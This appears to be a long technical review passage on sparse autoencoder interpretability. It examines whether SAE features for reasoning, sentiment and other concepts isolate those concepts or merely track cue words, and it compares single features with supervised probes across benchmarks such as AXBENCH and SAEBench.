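The main experiments cover three layers each of Google's open models Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 4B, and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The Gemma SAEs have 16,384 features each and the DeepSeek SAE has 65,536. The reasoning texts come from two collections, one of worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems and one of step-by-step answers to about 6,000 general questions. The ordinary text comes from the Pile, a large mixed collection of English writing. The team took 1,000 texts from each source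 and cut each to 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

A feature's score for a text is its highest value on any token. For each feature, the team computed Cohen's d between the scores for reasoning and ordinary text. They dropped features with a d below 0.3, an AUC below 0.6 or no statistically significant difference, and kept the 100 with the highest d. The kept features had the mean d of 0.675 to 1.043 mentioned earlier, across 14 combinations of model, layer and collection. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

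Features with a large effect can still be weak detectors. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the 100 features with the highest AUC on the mathematics texts have a mean d of 0.83 but a mean AUC of 0.667. Two normal distributions with that d would give an AUC of 0.72. Many candidates also respond to ordinary text. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, their average score on ordinary text was 75% of their average on reasoning text, although a few features with very large values may dominate both averages.

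The selection uses each feature's highest value, so it favours features that respond strongly to one token over those that are moderately active throughout an argument. The AUC limit of 0.6 also excludes features that respond to too few of the texts, even if they have no false positives. For example, a feature that perfectly detected proof by contradiction could not become a candidate if only 5% of the texts used it. A writer often does little more than announce a plan in 64 tokens, as in many of the published examples.

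In the same Gemma layer, the lists of 100 candidate features from the two collections had between 11 and 32 in common. Random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the collections have some content in common, but most candidates probably track something particular to one collection.

### Inserting a feature's strongest tokens

To test whether words alone activate a candidate feature, the team listed the tokens, pairs and triples on which the feature was most active on average in the reasoning texts. They then inserted some of these into ordinary text in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding one triple. For each feature, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and used the method that gave the largest d.

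They called a feature token-driven if this d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven if it was at least 0.2. They called a feature context-dependent if d was below 0.2 or the difference was not significant. The table gives some of the results, including two for further models from the appendix.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Mean d, reasoning vs ordinary | Mean d, altered vs ordinary | Token-driven (d ≥ 0.8) | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) |
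|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 0.888 | 1.471 | 66% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 0.835 | 0.539 | 23% | 45% |
| DeepSeek distill, layer 19 | Mathematics | 0.675 | 0.899 | 46% | 77% |
| DeepSeek distill, layer 19 | General | 0.781 | 0.521 | 25% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 0.851 | 0.909 | 37% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | General | 0.764 | 0.294 | 6% | 43% |

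According to the abstract, inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of candidates. That range covers the 14 main combinations and counts every effect of at least 0.2, which can be a slight rise in the average. Large effects occur in 23% to 66% of candidates. The small effects are unlikely to be noise, because with 500 texts in each group, there is less than a 1% chance that any of eight ineffective methods would reach 0.2. The older Gemma 2 models depend much less on single tokens.

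In the first row of the table, adding a few tokens to ordinary text changed the features more than replacing it with real reasoning did. The results for Gemma 3 12B were less uniform. At layer 22, inserting tokens closed 94% of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text in the mean score, but only 36% in the median.

The test compares altered passages with unaltered text, so part of the shift could come from disrupting a passage with any stray words. Inserting random tokens would measure that part. With that caveat, the test shows that a few added words can produce false positives in many candidate features. It does not rule out that these features also respond to other things, because a feature could detect both the word "wait" and a real change of plan.

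*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that much the same words accompany high activation of reasoning-related features across model families. Its word clouds for Qwen3-8B add up activation over the top five features, which can hide differences between them because the feature with the largest values can dominate the combined list. In one of the two modes compared in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), for example, a single feature supplied 82% of the entries in a ranking of tokens across the top 20 features on easy problems, and 100% on hard ones.

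### Searching for counterexamples

Across the 14 combinations, 364 context-dependent features remained. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them, at most 20 per combination, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini received a feature's strongest tokens and examples and generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. To find false positives, it wrote text that fitted this hypothesis but contained no reasoning. To find false negatives, it paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the feature most.

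A false positive had to raise the feature above half of its highest value on the original reasoning texts, and a false negative had to keep it below 5% of that value. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each.

Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B detects the phrase "First, I need to" and activates on the word "I", although its top examples are solutions to simple arithmetic problems, such as working out how many marbles Olivia has after finding two more. A text about cleaning that began "First, I need to wipe the table" activated the feature as strongly as the arithmetic did, at about 677. The feature did not activate when Gemini rewrote the marble problem as instructions to note the seven marbles and add two, although the calculation was the same.

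This feature had passed the insertion test, which adds at most three tokens in a row and so could not insert the whole phrase. Another of the 20 features published for this layer detects the same phrase. The context-dependent group therefore includes some features that detect fixed wording, and the insertion test understates how many candidates do so.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and it classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Another 126 tests, on three more models and with two other ways of ranking features, also found no genuine features. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives figures, three quarters needed only one or two rounds of search, and three features reached the limit of ten.

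### Why sparsity can favour cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about how this could happen. They write an activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue, such as a recurring word, and contributes the same amount $a$ every time. The vector $g$ stands for everything that differs between reasoning texts, such as phrasing and the choice of steps. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has one feature for each, so without a penalty it would reconstruct $h$ perfectly.

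Because the directions are at right angles, an L1 penalty acts on each feature separately, as in the earlier one-feature example. The value $z_i$ of feature $i$ is the amount of $h$ along its direction, moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if that amount is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once and otherwise survives. The variation has to divide its total among $k-1$ directions, so a typical amount along each is $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As the number of directions grows, nearly all these amounts fall below $\lambda/2$ and disappear. The theorem bounds what remains:

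$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so that the cue and the variation are equally large. The cue keeps a value of 0.75, or 56% of its squared size, however many directions the variation covers. The exact formula behind the bound gives these values for the variation:

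| Directions that share the variation | Typical amount along each | Squared size kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.24% |

JumpReLU training penalizes the number of active features, which has a similar effect because it removes every amount whose square is below $\lambda$. For TopK with $K$ active features, the paper proves that the share kept is at most $\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\right)$ when the variation covers $k$ directions. This bound also tends to zero as $k$ grows, but more slowly. With 64 active features, it is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, until the variation covers about 1,100 directions.

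Unlike in feature absorption, no features compete for the same cases here. The variation disappears because it is spread too thinly.

### What the theorem implies for scale

The dictionary in the theorem already contains every relevant direction, so on this account poor isolation comes from the training objective. With $\lambda$ fixed, a wider dictionary or more data would not recover the lost variation. Reducing $\lambda$ would recover it but make more features active per token.

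That conclusion depends on the variation having no structure. Real reasoning contains recurring patterns that an extra feature could learn, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, while evenly spread random noise has none. A wider dictionary could give a common pattern its own feature, and the penalty is smaller for one large value than for many small ones. The theorem therefore does not establish whether width helps with narrower concepts within reasoning.

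A more basic assumption is that the only thing all reasoning texts share is a cue. The mathematics doesn't require $v_1$ to represent a word. If the model had one stable direction for reasoning itself, the same proof would show that sparsity preserves it. The theorem explains why an SAE would find cues if reasoning has no such direction, but it gives no evidence that reasoning lacks one.

The model also leaves out superposition, since its directions never overlap, and assumes the encoder always finds the best possible values. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

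The experiments do not vary dictionary size within one model. The DeepSeek SAE is four times as wide as the Gemma SAEs, and its training data included reasoning traces. Its candidate features still had the lowest mean d of the three main models on both collections, and none of the 40 tested with Gemini passed. Because the language model differs too, this is only weak evidence that width and suitable data do not help.

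### How much the failures prove

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a genuine feature is strict, and the search makes it stricter. Gemini can try up to 50 texts of each kind, and the search ends after three successes of each. This shows that the feature and the concept can occur without each other, but not how often that happens in ordinary text. A feature with 95% precision and 95% recall could fail to count as genuine. The features may well be much worse than that, but measuring their precision and recall would take a random sample of labelled texts.

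Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One false positive for feature 14872 describes someone checking the recommended tyre pressure and working out which tyre looks low, which is arguably practical reasoning. One supposed paraphrase for feature 491 says only that context helps AI systems interpret users, with no visible steps. If a paraphrase drops the reasoning, a reasoning feature should not activate on it. Gemini wrote the examples and gave the final verdict, so human judgements of a sample would be a useful check.

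The study also lacks a positive control, a detector known to be good that passes the same search. A probe trained with labels on the same activations could serve as one. If the probe passed, the activations would contain the information but the SAE would lack a feature for it. If the probe failed too, either the test is too strict or the model has no single direction for reasoning that survives changes of wording.

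All candidate features came from a contrast between two kinds of text, so features that ranked low in that contrast remain untested. The paper notes that its results also do not rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. If reasoning is spread out, the SAE might still preserve the information even though no single feature isolates it, just as Tam's probe on all features recovered political party.

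Finally, the model reads these texts but does not have to solve the problems in them. The tests measure whether a feature detects written reasoning in the input. A feature could fail these tests and still matter when the model works out its own answer.

### The studies in question and a partial reply

The study questions a common way of finding reasoning features. Galichin and colleagues (2025), who trained the DeepSeek SAE, looked for features that activate selectively on a list of words associated with reasoning. Fang and colleagues (2026) chose features that make such words more likely in the output. Both methods therefore select features for their link to particular words. Venhoff and colleagues (2025), Chen and colleagues (2025), and Li and colleagues (2025) instead compared activations on reasoning and other text, and Ma and colleagues follow this approach. Ma and colleagues did not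 test each feature named in these studies, so their results cast doubt on the method more than on any particular published feature.

Much of the earlier evidence came from steering, which made models reason at greater length or with more confidence. Steering a feature that detects cue words could have the same effect, because a model made to write "wait" more often will then continue as it usually does after that word. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats the findings as compatible, since a feature can change how a model reasons even if tests undermine its label as an abstract reasoning feature.

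The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues adds little. They pushed three features in Gemma 3 12B to twice their highest observed value, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call the changes minimal in the abstract, but two of these are large drops. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's four-choice questions, so the intervention that produced 13.6% may simply have disrupted the output.

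Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Beyond Token Scale*. They accept the problem and change how they train the SAE. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation for one token at a time. All their SAEs have 65,536 features and use the same billion tokens of text, with activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

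The researchers looked for one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (giving up one plan for another). They chose each feature and its cut-off before testing it on new passages. When they removed words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking still detected 66% of passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original passages, however, one of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall across the five kinds of reasoning.

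Dividing a billion tokens into passages gives about 5 million averages, or 77 per feature, while the token-level SAEs had about 15,000 tokens per feature. The SAE trained on averages still did better on the test without cue words, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the token-level failure. The content of each training example seems to matter more here than the number of examples. However, the Mean-Chunk feature still misses a third of the passages, and it may rely on cues other than the removed words, such as typical events in stories about failed plans.

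### Sentiment and formality

Concepts other than reasoning also have single features with medium or large effects. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) report d for individual features in four diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The table gives the largest absolute value of d at the deepest layer for which they trained an SAE.

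| Model | Positive vs negative sentiment | Formal vs informal | Sport vs business |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, 124 million parameters | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| SEDD, 124 million parameters | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | 0.44 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| DREAM, 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 1.14 | 1.67 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with those for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues computed d over single tokens in partly masked text, while the reasoning study used one maximum per text. Single tokens vary a lot, and averaging over $n$ independent tokens would multiply d by $\sqrt{n}$. The gain would be smaller in real text, where tokens depend on each other. Even so, a sentiment feature with a d of 0.5 per token could separate whole reviews much better than it separates single tokens. The table also gives the best feature in each case, not the mean of 100.

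The tokens that these features promote in the output again suggest that the features respond to cues. MDLM's strongest sentiment feature is more active on negative reviews and promotes runs of exclamation and question marks. LLaDA's strongest formality feature is more active on informal text and promotes misspellings such as "alot" and "ect". Responding to cues is less of a problem for formality than for reasoning, because spelling is part of what makes a text informal.

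A feature can also have similar effect sizes for two different concepts. In SEDD, feature 9697 promotes words such as "government" and "privatization". It separates business from sport with a d of 0.57 and formal from informal text with a d of 0.56. Someone who tested only one of these contrasts could have labelled it a business feature or a formality feature, depending on which one they tested.

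## Single features against supervised detectors on many concepts

The studies of political party and reasoning each examined one concept, and the reasoning study did not run its search on a detector already known to be good. Benchmarks fill both gaps by covering dozens or hundreds of labelled concepts and, in some cases, comparing features with detectors that researchers trained with labels on the same activations. The results depend heavily on how researchers chose the feature for each concept.

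### Features chosen by label or by performance

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model. The concepts are descriptions that the site Neuronpedia gives to features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Every concept therefore comes with a feature that supposedly detects it.

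For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included the concept. Gemma's responses to other instructions were the negative examples. The test set also contained hard negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

| Detector | Use of the labelled examples | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature whose published label is the concept | None | 0.695 |
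| SAE feature with the highest AUC in training | Choosing the feature | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | Weighting each word | 0.914 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | None | 0.929 |
| Probe on the activations | Fitting a direction | 0.940 |
| Difference in means | Computing a direction | 0.942 |

People usually quote the first row against SAEs. The second row shows that most of the deficit comes from picking the wrong feature, since choosing the feature by performance closes 90% of the gap between the label-matched feature and the best method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result in the first row is partly due to the automated descriptions, which tend to name single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. The remaining difference of 0.025 means that the chosen feature puts 8.3% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.8% for the difference in means.

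An AUC of 0.917 is still weak evidence of isolation, because counting words does equally well. A feature can score highly on this data by responding to vocabulary. The texts also differ in style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. Any method that uses the example labels, including choosing the best feature, could pick up some of that difference. The feature chosen by its own label could not benefit in this way, so the 90% may be somewhat too high.

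Rare concepts are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Averaged over the four layers, F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.28 for the label-matched feature and from 0.92 to 0.75 for the difference in means. The 0.74 was already poor, since labeling every text positive gives 0.67 when half the texts are positive. The published comparison omits the feature chosen by performance, so it does not show how well the best single feature detects a rare concept.

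Choosing features that were better detectors did not improve steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the features chosen by AUC scored 0.157 and the label-matched ones scored 0.165, while prompting the model scored 0.894.

Defenders of SAEs can object that these comparisons test the wrong use. A supervised detector needs someone to name the concept and collect examples first, as Wu and colleagues point out, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody was looking for. The objection is reasonable, but it narrows what a single feature is useful for. Anyone who has labelled examples can compute a difference in means, which detects the concept better than the best feature does. Without labelled examples, they have to trust the feature's description, and the AUC in that case was 0.695.

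### One feature, five features and a full probe

The public benchmark *SAEBench* starts from concepts that people labelled for other purposes, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Its eight measures cover reconstruction, automated descriptions, the detection of known concepts, feature absorption, and whether intervening on one concept leaves others unchanged.

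The benchmark chooses features for a concept by comparing each feature's mean value on texts with and without the concept. It then trains a linear probe on the one, two or five features with the largest differences. Karvonen and colleagues focus on the result for one feature because it is the most useful to a person reading the SAE. But choosing features by their means can miss the best detector, because a feature with very large values on a few of the texts that contain the concept can have a larger difference in means than one that is moderately active on all of them.

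The benchmark mainly compares SAEs with each other. Its creators say that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept for coverage. They also warn that a dictionary of unlimited width could store each activation as its own feature. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with just one active feature per token, but the features would explain nothing.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives probing scores for a public Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 65,000 features. The second row comes from a later version of the test with many more datasets.

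| Test | Accuracy with one feature | Accuracy with five features |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 5 datasets | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Later version, 113 datasets | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Using five features instead of one nearly halves the errors on the original datasets, whereas the extra four would help little if one feature isolated each concept. The gain is much smaller on the 113 datasets, but one in five answers there is still wrong with five features, so the smaller gain does not mean that single features isolate concepts better.

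Chanin also examined whether the benchmark can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. The original one-feature score varies enough across random seeds on the same SAE that a single run can separate two SAEs only if they differ by about 3.5 points. With 113 datasets, 0.4 points is enough. Two other measures did worse. Both come close to testing isolation directly, because they remove the features most closely linked to one concept and check whether classifiers for other concepts still work. On synthetic data with known answers, one of them ranked better SAEs lower when it removed many features. Chanin advises against using either measure. These problems weaken part of the evidence in SAEBench for Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once and which Karvonen and colleagues found best at separating concepts.

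The 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison with supervised methods. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose mean activation at the last token of a text differed most between the two classes. Their baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on the original activations.

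For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance, and they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. SAE probes did not help when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected a small set of meaningful features to be an advantage in these conditions.

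In a direct comparison, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes used each feature's highest value over the whole text, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines also combined tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. Each probe could use up to 128 features, which made the task easier than it would be with a single feature.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs with about 16,000 to one million features and found that width mattered relatively little to the probes' success, while a higher L0 improved it. This suggests that small dictionaries are not the main cause of the deficit, but probes on many features cannot show whether single features isolate concepts better in a wider dictionary. Newer SAE designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*,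 the researchers add that lower reconstruction error does not seem to have led to better probing under difficult conditions.

### New kinds of text

Many single features do well on familiar text. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. It responded more strongly to the English than to any of the translations into 15 languages.

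The feature detects the English phrase almost perfectly, so this is a failure only if the feature is labeled as a detector of the concept. In that case, it misses instances that no English test set could reveal. Logistic regression on the activations usually generalized better than the SAE probes when the researchers changed the language, the spelling of names or the style of the test examples. Removing features with irrelevant descriptions from the SAE probes recovered only a small part of the loss, so the main problem was that the relevant features did not generalize.

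Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar requests, but were clearly worse on new kinds.

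The team then trained SAEs further on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap, so unsuitable training text was only part of the problem. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on new requests than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information that no choice of features could recover.

After these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority but stressed that it did not consider SAEs useless. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3 models of every size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

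### Finding problems in the labels

Kantamneni and colleagues also provide some evidence that single features can help researchers discover flaws in test data. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responds mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The feature reflected this difference in punctuation, so it is useless as a detector of AI writing.

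Another feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences. It often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, an established collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. A vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences that the vote marked as mislabelled, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression on the activations.

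The test on mislabelled sentences favours a feature learned without labels. Being right on these sentences means disagreeing with the original label, so a detector that fits those labels less closely gains automatically. Over all sentences, the three were about equally accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same flaws in both datasets with logistic regression, by reading the texts where it was most confident or disagreed most with the labels. The SAE's advantage was convenience, since public sites already list descriptions and examples for its features, but these still need checking. One feature that detects Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 was described as being about the names of researchers.

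### Features compared with neurons

A sparse autoencoder feature can fall short of a supervised detector and still be a large improvement on neurons, which was the original aim. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared features directly with neurons in Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They used five datasets, with classes such as parts of speech, emotions and news topics.

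Their measure asks how differently one unit, a neuron or a feature, behaves on each of $k$ concepts. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's values on concept $i$, and $M$ the average of these distributions. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the separability of the unit is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The score for a layer is the average over all its units. These are the results for Gemma:

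| Dataset | Neurons | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Features score higher than neurons on every dataset, and the wider SAE scores higher than the narrower one. Features also overlap less across parts of speech. About 38% of the neurons with the highest mean values were the same for all four classes, compared with about 18% of the features in the narrower SAE.

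Separability is a weaker requirement than isolation, though. A feature that is active on all four news topics, but at four different strengths, can score close to 1. The published distributions for SAE features also start well above zero, so they seem to leave out the texts on which a feature is inactive. If so, the score doesn't measure recall.

Rare features also have an advantage because Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall within one concept. If a feature is active on only two news texts, there is a one-in-four chance that both have the same topic, even if the feature has nothing to do with topics. The average feature is active on 0.7% of inputs in the smaller SAE and 0.14% in the larger one, so the larger SAE could score higher simply because its features have fewer chances to be active on a second concept. Recalculating the scores with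 shuffled concept labels would show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

The interventions in the same study avoid this problem. Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed the units linked to one concept and compared the drop in the model's accuracy on that concept with the average drop on the others. When they reduced a unit's values according to how typical each value was of the target concept, SAE features gave more precise results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Features were more precise in all 40 with another method of partial suppression, but in only 19 when the units were switched off completely. Switching a feature off should work especially well if it represents only one concept. The features evidently make concepts easier to separate, but using that advantage required labelled examples to work out which values belong to which concept.

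Together with the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues, this is good evidence that features are more selective than neurons. The size of the difference is less certain, because rarity may inflate the scores.

### Human labels and the model's own units

A feature can also fail a benchmark because people's concepts differ from the model's. If a model represents "orange" and "upper body" separately, no feature will match the label "orange upper body", but this doesn't necessarily mean the SAE is flawed.

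This is easier to examine in image models, because researchers can change one property of a picture and leave the rest alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they picked the feature with the highest F1. They also built small groups of features by repeatedly adding the one that best covered the cases still missing.

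Groups of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. In one SAE trained on the bird photographs, half of the attributes needed no more than five features when the method could use up to 20, and a few needed more than ten. Even the groups matched the labels much less well than linear probes trained on the same outputs. The labels were therefore more linearly separable in those outputs than the SAE features showed, so the SAEs recovered only part of the relevant information.

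The mismatches had several causes. The features matched to "orange upper parts" responded to orange birds in general, including those with orange only on their underside. The feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including some with no visible ball. Purple undersides were so rare in the photographs that the SAE had no feature for them. Other mismatches were annotation errors, where the feature was right. All of these mismatches lower the score, but only the tennis feature clearly followed a correlated cue.

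Klotz and colleagues then used an image editor to create 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differ by one missing object. A feature that detects an attribute should become active when the editor adds the attribute and inactive when the editor removes it. In TopK SAEs, features matched the labels on bird photographs better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries offer more candidates, so one is more likely to match the labels by coincidence or by responding to a correlated cue. Even SAEs with random weights matched the labels better as they grew.

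Features matched to attributes that the editor was not supposed to change still changed state in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues regard these rates as low, but they are not negligible for a test of isolation. The editor may, however, have altered some of those attributes by mistake.

The researchers recommend medium-sized dictionaries, but their experiment does not separate the effect of width from that of the amount of data. The bird collection has about 6,000 training images, each giving one vector, so the largest SAEs had fewer than two images per feature. On new bird photographs, two of the four SAE types reconstructed the data less well as they grew, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The scenes provide better evidence because there are many more of them and reconstruction kept improving with width. The response to edits still declined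 at the largest sizes for three of the four types with CLIP, while the decline with DINOv2 was mild.

*SynthSAEBench* avoids the problem of human labels by using synthetic data, for which the researchers define the true units themselves. As Chanin describes it, each artificial activation is a sum of a few directions out of 16,384, some of them arranged in hierarchies so that a specific unit can be active only when its general parent is. Probes on SAE features still do poorly, and changing L0 trades precision against recall, so mismatched labels cannot fully explain the results on real models. However, the recommended SAEs in this test have only 4,096 features, a quarter of the number of true units, so too narrow a dictionary could cause part of the failure.

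### Weaker descriptions for the features that matter most

An average over all features gives a rare feature as much weight as one that contributes to most reconstructions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of an input's total activation. They sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. Their standard is an "atomic interpretable unit" basis, in which features and concepts would ideally correspond one to one.

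A language model described each feature from its examples. A second model, given only that description, ranked three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This difference is small (Cohen's d of −0.278 across SAEs) and varies by SAE type. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, and not significant for JumpReLU. The overall difference persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that are active equally often. Like other scores for descriptions, this one does not measure how well a feature detects a labelled concept.

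Dominant features also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical. In the median SAE, features in the dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

One pair of features in a small model shows how this can hide a concept. The first is active on "the", and the second on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common, yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to prompts on which neither feature was active, both made the same next word more likely, by similar amounts. They call this feature sharding. If the shared direction stands for a single concept, each feature detects it only in certain contexts, and someone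 who finds only one of them will underestimate how often the model uses the concept. Standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity would not reveal the split.

### Effects on the output

A feature that reliably detects a concept might still have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B across many prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. If a feature has one consistent effect, removing it should change the scores in nearly the same direction every time.

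The first set of features came from a task about cities and countries. A training procedure had selected them because changing them together makes the model give a different country for a city without changing the city's language or other facts. Few of the features with enough data had a single consistent direction: 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE. Between 14% and 36% had effects confined to a few directions. The second set came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and only 3 of its 239 features had a single consistent direction.

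Features from the second set affect the model's output. Removing nine of them together from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Their effects vary between prompts because copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise the scores of different words. Removing a feature for France can likewise favour Japan in one prompt and Spanish in another, depending on which answers the prompt makes plausible.

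Inconsistent steering effects are therefore not evidence that a feature detects its concept badly, but they make steering a less reliable way to confirm a label, because the result for a few prompts may not hold for others. The experiments compare SAE features only with each other. Testing a supervised direction, such as a difference in means, the same way would show whether the inconsistency is specific to SAE features or common to any single direction at that layer.

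## Features that are active on a large share of tokens

Most SAE features are active on well under 1% of tokens, but dictionaries usually also contain some that are active on 10% to 50%. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) says that researchers there often assumed these dense features were noise. A better training method should remove them if they are a fault of training, but if they reflect signals that the model carries on most tokens, removing them will lose those signals or spread them over other features.

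Density also limits what a feature can isolate. If a concept occurs on 1% of tokens and a feature is active on 30%, the feature's precision is only about 3%, even if it never misses the concept. A dense feature can therefore isolate only a common property, such as being a noun. The problem is worse when a feature is used to classify whole texts. A feature active on a random 10% of tokens would be active at least once in 99.5% of 50-token texts. Real activations cluster, which lowers that figure, but a dense feature being active somewhere in a text is still poor evidence that the text contains the concept.

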